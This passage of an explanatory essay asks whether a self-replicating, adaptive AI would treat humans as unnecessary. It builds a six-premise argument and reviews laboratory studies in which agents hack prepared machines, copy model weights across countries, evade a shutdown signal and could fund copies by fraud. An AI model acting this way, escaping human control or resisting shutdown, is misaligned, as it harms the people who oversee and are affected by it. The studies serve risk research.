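# Would a self-replicating, adaptive AI come to see humans as unnecessary?

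## The question and the argument behind it

A self-replicating, adaptive AI is an artificial intelligence system that can make working copies of itself and adjust to new conditions without human help. If such a system also ran its own power stations, repaired its own machines and built new ones, it could carry on even if every person died. The question is whether it would then still give any weight to human lives and interests. Writers have asked versions of this question since the 1860s, long before anyone could build a machine that learned.

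People often confuse two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a self-replicating, adaptive AI could do without humans, or would still need them or at least do better with them around. The second is whether its goals would lead it to treat humans as though they did not matter once it could do without them.

### From Butler to Hawking

The English writer Samuel Butler published an early and unusually clear version of the argument while farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the pen name Cellarius, applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to watches and steam engines. Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people were building their own successors. In time, he wrote, man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.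 He expected the machines to be kind masters, looking after people as a farmer looks after the animals he lives on. Steam engines could not breed, so they needed people to build, feed and mend them, and depended on people "for even the continuance of their species".

That argument depends entirely on the breeding of machines, and Butler was not quite consistent about it. At one point in the letter he wrote that the production of new machines would stay in human hands for ever. A few lines later he allowed that machines might acquire reproductive organs, since people would profit by giving them some. He left open how the machines would treat people after that, and ended the letter with a call for war to the death against every machine.

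It is tempting to fill the gap by turning Butler's reason round: the machines are kind because they need people, so they will stop being kind when they don't. That doesn't follow. Dependence may be one reason for kindness among several, and removing it leaves the others where they were. Nor was dependence ever much of a guarantee, given that farmers depend on sheep and eat them. (Butler noticed this, and pointed out that machines at least could not eat people.)

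Butler returned to the subject in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines because they feared what the machines would become. Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, describes how the novel explores an alternative to one engine giving birth to another. A complicated machine is more like "a city or society", with each part coming from its own specialised makers, some of which may belong to another species. Clover needs bees to reproduce, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. On this view, people are already part of the machines' reproductive system, and the important questions are how large a part they play and whether machines could take it over. These questions are more useful for thinking about a modern data centre than whether one computer can build another.

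Alan Turing, the British mathematician, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The worry later took a second form, in which people become unnecessary as thinkers as well as mechanics. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this form to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than every person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

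Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, gave the worry its best-known title with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported it as a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy singled out those technologies because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision and ignored the social forces that shape what becomes of a technology.

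In a 2017 interview with Wired, the physicist Stephen Hawking argued that because people design computer viruses, "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself". The result, he said, will be a new form of life that outperforms humans, as quoted in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'*. Hawking had made the claim before, as Price (2017) noted in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates had voiced similar fears. Other experts, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), thought such warnings were needless fear-mongering that might rest on far-fetched takeover scenarios.

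The lines the press quoted move quickly from an AI that copies itself to one that outperforms people and then replaces them. The last step needs a premise about the system's goals, because outperforming people doesn't by itself lead to replacing them. Cars are faster than every sprinter, for example, but people still compete in sprinting.

### Models, weights, agents and goals

The systems that now make Butler's worry a serious one run on *models*. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a reply or a command to another program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number that engineers call a *weight*.

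Developers set the weights through *training* rather than by hand. The network processes an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce any error in the output. This repeats across enormous amounts of text, images or other data. After a long first stage in which the model learns general patterns, developers usually train it further by rewarding outputs they want and penalizing those they don't.

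A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, so copying the file copies the model. No animal can copy itself so exactly, though the copied model still needs chips, electricity and supporting software to run. Because an algorithm found the numbers, developers cannot simply read them to learn what the model will do in a new situation. Bengio and colleagues count the poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

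An *agent* is a model that someone has set up to take actions over many steps with tools, such as a web browser. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. The scenario concerns agents because a model that only answers questions has no way to copy itself.

The word *goal* needs defining, because no number in the file is labelled as one. Here, an agent has a goal if its actions tend towards some outcome and change when something gets in the way. For example, an agent that looks after a website might restart the server when it crashes, move the site to another server if restarting fails, and write to the owner if the account runs out of money. Anyone could predict these actions by assuming that the agent is trying to keep the site up, and that is enough to call this its goal. Such a goal may be vague, one of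 many, or present only in some settings. Burden and colleagues point out that people, who are often angry or sad and choose badly, do not obviously act to maximise any single quantity, and that it is unclear whether very capable AI systems would.

An agent can also end up with a goal its developers did not intend, in which case it is *misaligned*. Suppose the developers reward the website agent whenever a monitoring page shows a green light. In training, the light is green exactly when the site is up. The agent may come to pursue the green light rather than a working site, and nobody will notice until the light stops matching the site's status.

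To "see" people as unnecessary, a system needs only a belief and a preference. The belief is an internal record that its plans work out as well without people as with them, and this record affects its choices. The preference is a ranking of outcomes that shows in its choices. A chess program that gives up a pawn to win a queen sees the pawn as expendable in this sense, though nobody supposes that the program has feelings.

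Whether an AI would come to see humans as unnecessary doesn't depend on whether it is conscious, though consciousness may matter a great deal for what people owe to AI systems. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, the narrator of George Eliot's last book, published in 1879, foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and that outlast humanity with no awareness at all, filling the planet with mute orations and no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence". People also need to predict what an agent built on a language model will do next, and talking about its beliefs and preferences is a workable way to do that, even for someone who doubts that language models really try to do anything. Burden and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2023 that the models of the day were merely completing text and had no opinions.

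### Four meanings of "unnecessary"

"Unnecessary" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- The system can survive without people: it would go on running, repairing and copying itself if they vanished.
- People have no *instrumental value* to it. They are no use as a means to anything it pursues, in the way that a hammer is of use to a carpenter.
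- People have no *final value* to it. Final value is the value something has for its own sake, as a friend's happiness has for most people.
- The system acts with *disregard*, giving people's lives and interests no weight when it decides what to do. This need not involve any hostility.

People fear that a self-replicating, adaptive AI would disregard humans. The reason they usually give is that it could survive alone or would have no use for anybody. Three ordinary cases show how much is missing from this argument.

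Being able to live without someone does not imply disregard for them. A grown child with a job and a flat can live without a parent and still telephone them every Sunday. It also doesn't imply that the person is useless, since the parent may be the best babysitter available.

A horse too old to ride is a harder case, because its owner pays for food and a vet and gets no work in return. Many owners keep the horse anyway because they value it for itself, while others sell it for slaughter. Both groups of horses are equally useless, so uselessness cannot explain why some are kept and others are slaughtered.

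Suppose builders find an anthill on their plot. They place no final value on ants, but a conservation law protects the nest with a heavy fine for damaging it. The builders move their trench and check on the nest every morning, even though they still don't value the ants for their own sake. A lack of final value doesn't lead to disregard as long as the ants' survival is a means to something the builders want.

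If the law is repealed, the builders dig the trench straight through the nest. They can manage without the ants, have no use for them and do not value them, though they do not hate them either. They disregard a second nest just as completely, but it survives because it is in a corner where nobody is digging.

Many people picture this last version of the anthill when they imagine an AI that no longer needs humanity. They may be right, but that outcome requires both that the builder has no reason to spare the ants and that the nest is in the way. The example also leaves out that a builder who sees neither sort of value in ants might still go round the nest because of a promise or a rule against killing things. Developers can try to train such a rule into a model, so anyone arguing for the bleak conclusion has to address that possibility too.

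### The argument in six premises

The argument for the bleak conclusion combines ideas from Butler, Good, and the later writers whom Burden and colleagues survey. The full argument is as follows.

1. The system can copy itself and adapt without help.
2. It can maintain and extend its physical base without people.
3. It gains nothing by trading with them.
4. It does not value them for their own sake.
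5. Their presence costs it something.
6. Nothing else outweighs that cost.

Therefore it disregards them.

Copying (1) and physical upkeep (2) need separate premises because a system could manage one and fail at the other. Hawking's computer virus copies itself very well, but it depends on machines that people build, power and keep switched on. A system that met both premises would be a self-sufficient AI, able to maintain itself and keep growing even if all humans were dead.

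Even self-sufficiency would not show that the system gains nothing from people (premise 3). Someone who could grow all their own potatoes may do better to buy them and spend the time on something else. But premise 3 does require self-sufficiency, because if the system needs people to keep its power stations going, it gains by dealing with them. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim about trade, and the claims about copying and upkeep are part of the case for believing that claim.

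Premise 4, about values, would be hard to accept if intelligence brought kindness with it. Butler seems to have assumed something similar, since the machines in his 1863 letter are free of jealousy and avarice and live in perpetual calm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies this link in his orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, premise 4 could be true of a very intelligent system. Whether it would be true of the systems developers actually build depends on what training produces. Even a system as calm as Butler's machines could harm people without hostility.

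Premise (5) is that having people around has drawbacks for the AI, because they occupy land, use energy and might try to switch it off. Premise (6) covers any other reason the AI might have to spare them, such as a trained rule against harming them or the risk that they would fight back.

A little notation shows how the pieces fit. Let $U$ be what people are worth to the system as a means, $F$ what they are worth to it for their own sake, $R$ the force of every other reason to leave them alone, and $C$ the cost of doing so. The system spares people when

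$$U + F + R > C.$$

Premise 3 sets $U$ to zero, and premise 4 sets $F$ to zero. Premise 5 makes $C$ greater than zero, and premise 6 keeps $R$ below $C$. The left side is therefore less than the right, and the people lose.

The argument is valid, then, but the inequality also shows where it is stronger than it needs to be and where it is fragile. It doesn't need $F$ to be exactly zero. A system that cared about people slightly would still push them aside if the cost of sparing them were larger than the care. In that case "disregard" is strictly the wrong word, since their interests got some weight and lost, as when a landlord feels bad about an eviction and goes ahead with it. The tenant may not appreciate the distinction. By the same reasoning a very small $F$ would be enough to save people if $C$ were smaller still, so a great deal turns on how much of what the system wants people would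 actually use up. (The inequality also treats all reasons as quantities on one scale. A system with an absolute rule against killing does not fit that very well, and one has to represent the rule as an enormous $R$.)

The conclusion requires all six premises to be true. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. The other 74 per cent would not necessarily be safe. A system that still needed technicians for its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but that reason would not protect anyone else, and the system might hold the technicians by force, as a farmer pens the sheep he needs. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A system could meet that definition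 while still depending on people for its electricity.

The same conclusion could follow even if premise 4, the one about values, is false at first. Suppose the developers succeed, and the original system values people for their own sake. It then copies itself, and the copies do the same. They learn different things in different places, and some may alter themselves. If regard for people slows a copy's spread even a little, copies without it could come to outnumber the others. Premise 4 would then become true over the generations without any human or machine having decided that it should. A good enough test of the original system could in principle catch a lack of regard that was there from the start. If regard was instead lost through copying, the original would have passed that test honestly, so we would need evidence about how faithfully goals pass from copy to copy and what the copies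 compete for.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described the mechanism soon after Butler's letter, in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. In his account, which Taylor and Dorin also recount, a machine makes others like itself, the descendants vary slightly, and those that supply themselves most easily with fuel are the most likely to keep running for a long time. Marshall thought natural selection might give such machines strong powers of sympathy and a moral character, and he did not expect them to turn callous.

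## Copying itself without human help

The first premise involves both copying and adapting. Copying is easier to test, and several research groups have tested it since late 2024. In their laboratories, AI models have made working copies of themselves on other computers, and some of those copies have made more. However, the two most ambitious tests used target machines that the researchers had made easy to take over.

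### What counts as self-replication

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an AI system creating, without human intervention, a separate, running copy of itself with the same functionality on a device it can access.

A model's weights do nothing while stored on a memory stick, so an AI has replicated itself only once the copy is running on suitable chips, with the agent's surrounding software, or *harness*, in place.

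The copy also has to keep running if the original stops. An agent that uses OpenAI's models over the internet could set up a second agent that does the same, but both would stop working if OpenAI switched off its server. Most replication tests therefore use *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

A computer worm is a closer comparison. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Worms have done this for decades without any intelligence, by following steps their programmers wrote in advance, and they tend to fail on machines the programmers didn't foresee. A criminal could attach a model's weights to an ordinary worm, but then the worm would do the copying. In the recent tests, the model works out the steps itself, which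 is new.

Self-replication also differs from building a better successor, which was Good's worry, because a copy is exactly as capable as the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes copying the weights, which is exact and takes few resources, from training an offspring from scratch, which is slow, resource-intensive and prone to errors. A system that only copies its weights doesn't need any skill at AI research.

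An AI that copies itself "without human help" may still need outside support, since every living thing needs some to reproduce. Hintze points out that viruses rely on a host for their whole metabolism and that people need a mate and a supply of amino acids. AI copies likewise need computers.

The definition from Pan and colleagues starts with a device the system can already use, and so leaves out much of what a copy would need in the wild. In 2025 a British government body set out the full list in a collection of tests, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*. It has four parts:

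- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
- obtaining weights, which means getting its own weights out of wherever the developer keeps them;
- replicating onto computers, by installing and starting itself on new machines;
- persisting there, by keeping hold of the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

Getting a copy of its own weights is easier for some models than for others. An open-weight model can download them from a public website, but a closed model such as Claude would have to get a closely guarded file out of its developer's data centre.

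### The first demonstrations

The earliest claim of success came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. (Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and developers measure a model's size by how many it has.) The researchers told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

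In three trials the Llama agent never worked out how to copy itself. It sometimes failed to recognize that a copy needs its own running model and set up a dummy server instead. In another failed run, an agent shut down its own model server because it suspected the server was in the way, and so ended itself.

The setup left out most of the difficulty. The agent began in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with enough chips to run two copies, and nothing was guarded. The trials tested only the third of the four parts, and an easy version of it. In a preliminary experiment with compressed models, the copy did go to a second machine on a local network. The researchers also reported that an agent had escaped shutdown by replicating, but they had added code that caught the shutdown signal and instructed the agent to replicate before it shut down.

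In a second, broader Fudan study in March 2025, Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, ten times each, on copying themselves to a separate environment that had only basic software installed. The agent had to transfer its files, find out what software was missing, install it and start everything up. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. No model below a certain score on a general test of ability succeeded. These results suggest that copying is ordinary computer administration, which models learn as their general ability improves. If copying requires no special skill, it would be hard to withhold the ability in training.

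RepliBench tested the other parts of self-replication, though its results are now out of date. The AI Security Institute ran seven leading models of the time through 65 tasks in 20 families, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. The best model had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families, or 9 counting only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, since a model had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. Models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed every time at the identity check required to open a bank account. They also struggled to get model weights past more realistic defences and to set up copies that would last.

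The Institute cautioned that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't copy itself, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, after reviewing two studies with conflicting findings. That rating was reasonable for the systems the paper covered, which go up to mid-2025, but the more important evidence comes from later models.

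### From one machine to the next

In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported a test of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Palisade gave an agent on one machine a single written instruction to take over a second machine and set up a working model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The results for the first copy follow.

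| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
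| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The second column matters because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to install. The 81 per cent is therefore how often one company's model succeeded in setting up another company's. By the strict definition, only the Qwen models replicated themselves, and the best did so a third of the time.

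The rates also exclude refusals, which were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 33 per cent to 15. Excluding refusals is right for measuring what a model can do. It may also be right for judging what would happen in practice, at least with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

Air and colleagues then let each copy replicate itself. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It took over a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. This single demonstration took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention, and it ended because the researchers stopped it. In repeated laboratory runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the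 first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

A 6 per cent success rate sounds too low to worry about, but a copy can try more than once. Suppose each copy makes $k$ attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. It then leaves $kp$ new copies on average, and the population grows if

$$kp > 1.$$

At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy needs on average about 17 attempts to replicate once. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts of that length within a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Whether the number of copies would grow therefore depends less on the success rate than on whether 17 suitable machines are within reach.

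The obvious objection to the Palisade study is that Air and colleagues built the targets themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described the targets as intentionally vulnerable. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally have. The agent did not have to search for a target, and the target always had the powerful chips that the model needed. Few computers on the open internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck would be finding ones that are both reachable and poorly protected.

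I would not carry the laboratory rates over to the real world, then.

The objection has less force against the trend. All three releases of Claude Opus took control of the target in nearly every run (36 of 36, 37 of 37 and 35 of 36). Almost all the improvement from 6 to 81 per cent came from the later steps of copying about 119 gigabytes of weights to the target and starting the model. Those steps aren't much easier on a target that is easy to break into, although a watchful owner might notice such a large transfer.

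Other groups have since built similar systems. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by the University of Toronto and its partners, that runs its AI model on the computers it has infected.

### Cheap devices

If powerful chips are the bottleneck, small models may be able to avoid it. Zhou and Freeman, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued in October 2026 that such models might be only months away from being able to replicate across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

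One of their experiments tested whether such hardware can run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of one. The Fudan agents sometimes needed more than 30 steps to copy themselves. If each step took 300 tokens, the boxes would need over six hours just to write them out.

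In a separate experiment on spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted an AI worm on one, with the task of reaching the others and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

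Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target machines didn't ask for a login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman had conceded part of this. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they described the result as an upper bound on real-world success and said the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

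That last detail is the most damaging because a replica must be able to do what the original did without relying on it, and a device that can't hold the directing model doesn't contain such a replica. Nothing replicated on the real television boxes, and what spread in the other test was directed by a model located elsewhere. Kurtzer is therefore right that neither experiment showed an AI replicating itself across household devices.

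However, the warning was a forecast based on a trend. Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. They call the estimate rough, and they expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Even at one doubling every three days, eight infected devices would become a million in about seven weeks if there were enough poorly protected devices and nobody intervened. Somebody would have to clean up each device, because there would be no central machine to switch off.

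The newest result, from November 2026, concerns the other route, in which a model trains its offspring. Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5 to write a 1,791-byte program that trains a tiny network only to write out that same program. Running the output trains the next network. Over three generations, between 14 and 15 of every 20 attempts reproduced the program exactly, and every error stopped the replication. Five of nine leading models also wrote programs that replicated in this way.

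These networks have about 1.2 million parameters and can do nothing else. For a large model, the same approach would mean teaching the offspring everything the parent knows, which Hintze found is not technically or economically feasible for now. A capable AI that wanted copies of itself would instead copy the file that contains its model.

### How copies might pay for themselves

A copy that pays for its own machine might last much longer than one on somebody else's machine, which lasts until the owner notices it. In 2024 the evaluation group METR described a threat model it called "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarize as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

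By rough arithmetic, such a population could grow only if its copies earned more than their rent. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At $1.50, a month costs $1,080. A copy that earned $3 an hour, through legitimate work or fraud, would have $1,080 left each month, enough to pay the first month's rent for a second copy. If every copy did the same, the population would double monthly and pass a thousand within ten months. With earnings of $2 an hour, each doubling would take three months, and with $1.40 the copies would run out of money and stop. Growth would also eventually slow because the copies would compete to offer the same services or run the same frauds.

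A model's ability to earn that much while hiding from the authorities is much less clear than its ability to copy itself. Neither Palisade's agents nor Anthropic's had to earn anything. The models in RepliBench got some money out of simulated people but couldn't pass the identity check for a bank account. Without an account, they would have depended on cryptocurrency or human accomplices. The AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better at the check because image generators were improving quickly.

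AI companies used to treat autonomous replication as a major threshold, but have since given it lower priority. Anthropic's safety policy at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

Self-replication could reasonably be ranked lower as a risk. A thousand copies of a mediocre model may be no worse than a persistent spam operation. The harm they could do depends on what each copy can do, which developers can test directly. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI going out of control on its own. The argument for ranking it higher is that replication is hard to undo. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model can normally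 withdraw it, but not if the model is paying to run on rented machines that nobody has found.

### Ability and motive

The copying half of premise 1 is now true under favourable conditions. An open-weight model can install itself without help on a machine it can reach that has the right chips and weak defences, and the copy can repeat the process. This is unproven for well-defended machines, for closed models that would have to steal their own weights, and for copies that must support themselves over months. Success rates have risen so quickly that those gaps may not last. Every copy would still run on hardware that people manufacture, power and repair.

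None of this is evidence that any model wants to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries, and they measured only capability. Their agents, like those at Fudan and Anthropic, replicated because they were instructed to. Air and colleagues also report that success in the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the Institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Some other experiments have produced copying that nobody asked for, usually under special conditions, and those results are relevant to motive.

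Hintze's tiny networks replicate but cannot represent a human being, so they cannot hold an opinion about one. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, was the most successful agent in Palisade's tests, but it installed a competitor's model, as instructed, which is hard to see as a sign of a survival instinct.

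## Adapting to any environment

Premise 1 requires the system to adapt as well as copy itself, because sooner or later a copy will land in an environment its predecessors never encountered. In the most alarming versions of the scenario, it can adapt to *any* environment. "Any" could mean every logically possible environment, every environment the laws of physics allow, or only those a system would encounter on Earth. Nothing could do best in every logically possible environment, but a system could outlast people without doing so.

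### Every logically possible environment

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result on this question in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Their setting is a search among a finite number of options, each with a fixed but unknown score. A search algorithm tries the options one at a time. It may use the scores so far to choose what to try next, and it never tries the same option twice. Let $f$ be the function that gives each option its score, and let $d_m$ be the list of scores the algorithm has seen after $m$ tries. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

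$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $P$ is the probability of getting that list and the sum runs over every possible function. Added up over all functions, any given list of scores is equally likely whichever algorithm does the searching. The same therefore holds for any measure of success calculated from the scores.

Suppose an agent arrives on a network with two other machines, A and B, each either open or locked, so there are four possible networks. Whichever machine it tries first, the agent gets in at once on two of the four. Finding A locked doesn't help it predict whether B is open, because B is open on one of the two remaining networks and locked on the other. On a real network, a locked machine would be a clue about its neighbour, since the same person probably set up both. But the sum over all functions includes as many networks where that clue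 is wrong as where it is right.

Therefore, no algorithm does best on every function. If one did at least as well as another on every function and better on at least one, its average would be higher, but by the theorem, the averages are equal.

The theorem covers searches through a fixed table of scores, whereas an agent's actions can change its surroundings. A simple construction gives the same conclusion for agents. For any agent, there is a possible environment that shuts down permanently if the agent starts with its most likely first move, but gives a reward after any other first move. An agent that never starts with that move does better there.

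Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. With 100 options and two possible scores, there are about $10^{30}$ such functions, and nearly all of them are patternless noise. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If it did, it would also prove that an experienced forager is no better at finding mushrooms than someone who wanders at random.

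### Giving simple environments more weight

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to rank agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They kept a very wide range of environments but counted simple ones for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns everything observed so far into a next action.
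- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
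- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program. An agent that copes with regular environments but fails in bizarre ones can therefore score far higher than an agent that does the reverse.

The measure has well-known problems. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an odd enough language can put any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top of the ranking.

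In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent and the environment only exchange signals, so nothing in the environment can delete the agent or corrupt its memory. The model therefore leaves out deletion, which is presumably the first thing a self-replicating AI would have to adapt to. Still, the formula gives "better at adapting in general" a definite meaning without requiring success in every environment.

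### Every environment that physics allows

Limiting the claim to physically possible environments rules out only some of the difficult cases. For example, someone who had read the agent's code could build the trap described above.

In other places, a system could not adapt because its hardware would melt or it would have no energy to compute. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and the surface of the Sun is at about 5,500 °C. Even an ideal computer gives off at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat when it erases one bit, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature that is only about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, but a place with no usable source of energy cannot supply even that.

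The physicist David Deutsch made the best case for optimism about physically possible environments in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that anything the laws of physics don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge, and that new knowledge can grow anywhere that has matter, energy and evidence. Even if he is right, the knowledge takes time to acquire, and an agent on a laptop with ten minutes of battery left may not have that time.

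### Adjusting tactics on Earth

The argument for the bleak conclusion concerns a system that could outlast people on Earth, so it requires only that the system cope with the computers, markets, power supplies and opponents it would find here. This is still demanding, and "adapting" covers several abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. An agent adjusts its tactics when one installer fails and it tries another. It has learned a lasting skill if it, or a later copy, gets the installation right on the first attempt next month. It redesigns itself if it changes its own weights or harness so that it becomes more capable.

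Current models are good at adjusting tactics. In one test, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The installer therefore did not get itself running, though installing a model of nearly the same size is a similar job.

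The devices included a Jetson Nano (a small Nvidia circuit board), a Mac, and a machine with a powerful gaming graphics card. Setting up a model on each tends to produce different errors, such as a mismatched driver or too little memory. The model read the error logs and wrote its own installation scripts, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

A much longer test took place in the video game Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered a newly generated world with one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon. Nobody gave them roles or a plan. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, divided up the work and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They spent about 13 of those hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

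The agents also died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes. Minecraft players respawn after dying, so the agents could learn from fatal mistakes. Software that keeps copies of itself could learn in a similar way as long as nobody investigates its failures, but the owners of real computer networks do investigate them. Minecraft is also one of the most written-about games in the world, so it is a poor example of an unfamiliar environment.

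Even a helpful change can make an agent perform worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents as they are given more tools, stored skills and specialist helper agents. Leading agents sometimes got worse at tasks they had already solved, by 34.7 per cent in the worst case, although their weights had not changed. An agent that gathers new tools as it spreads could have the same problem.

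### Learning lasting skills

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it loses whatever it discovers during a task unless it stores it somewhere. The simplest way to do that is to write it down.

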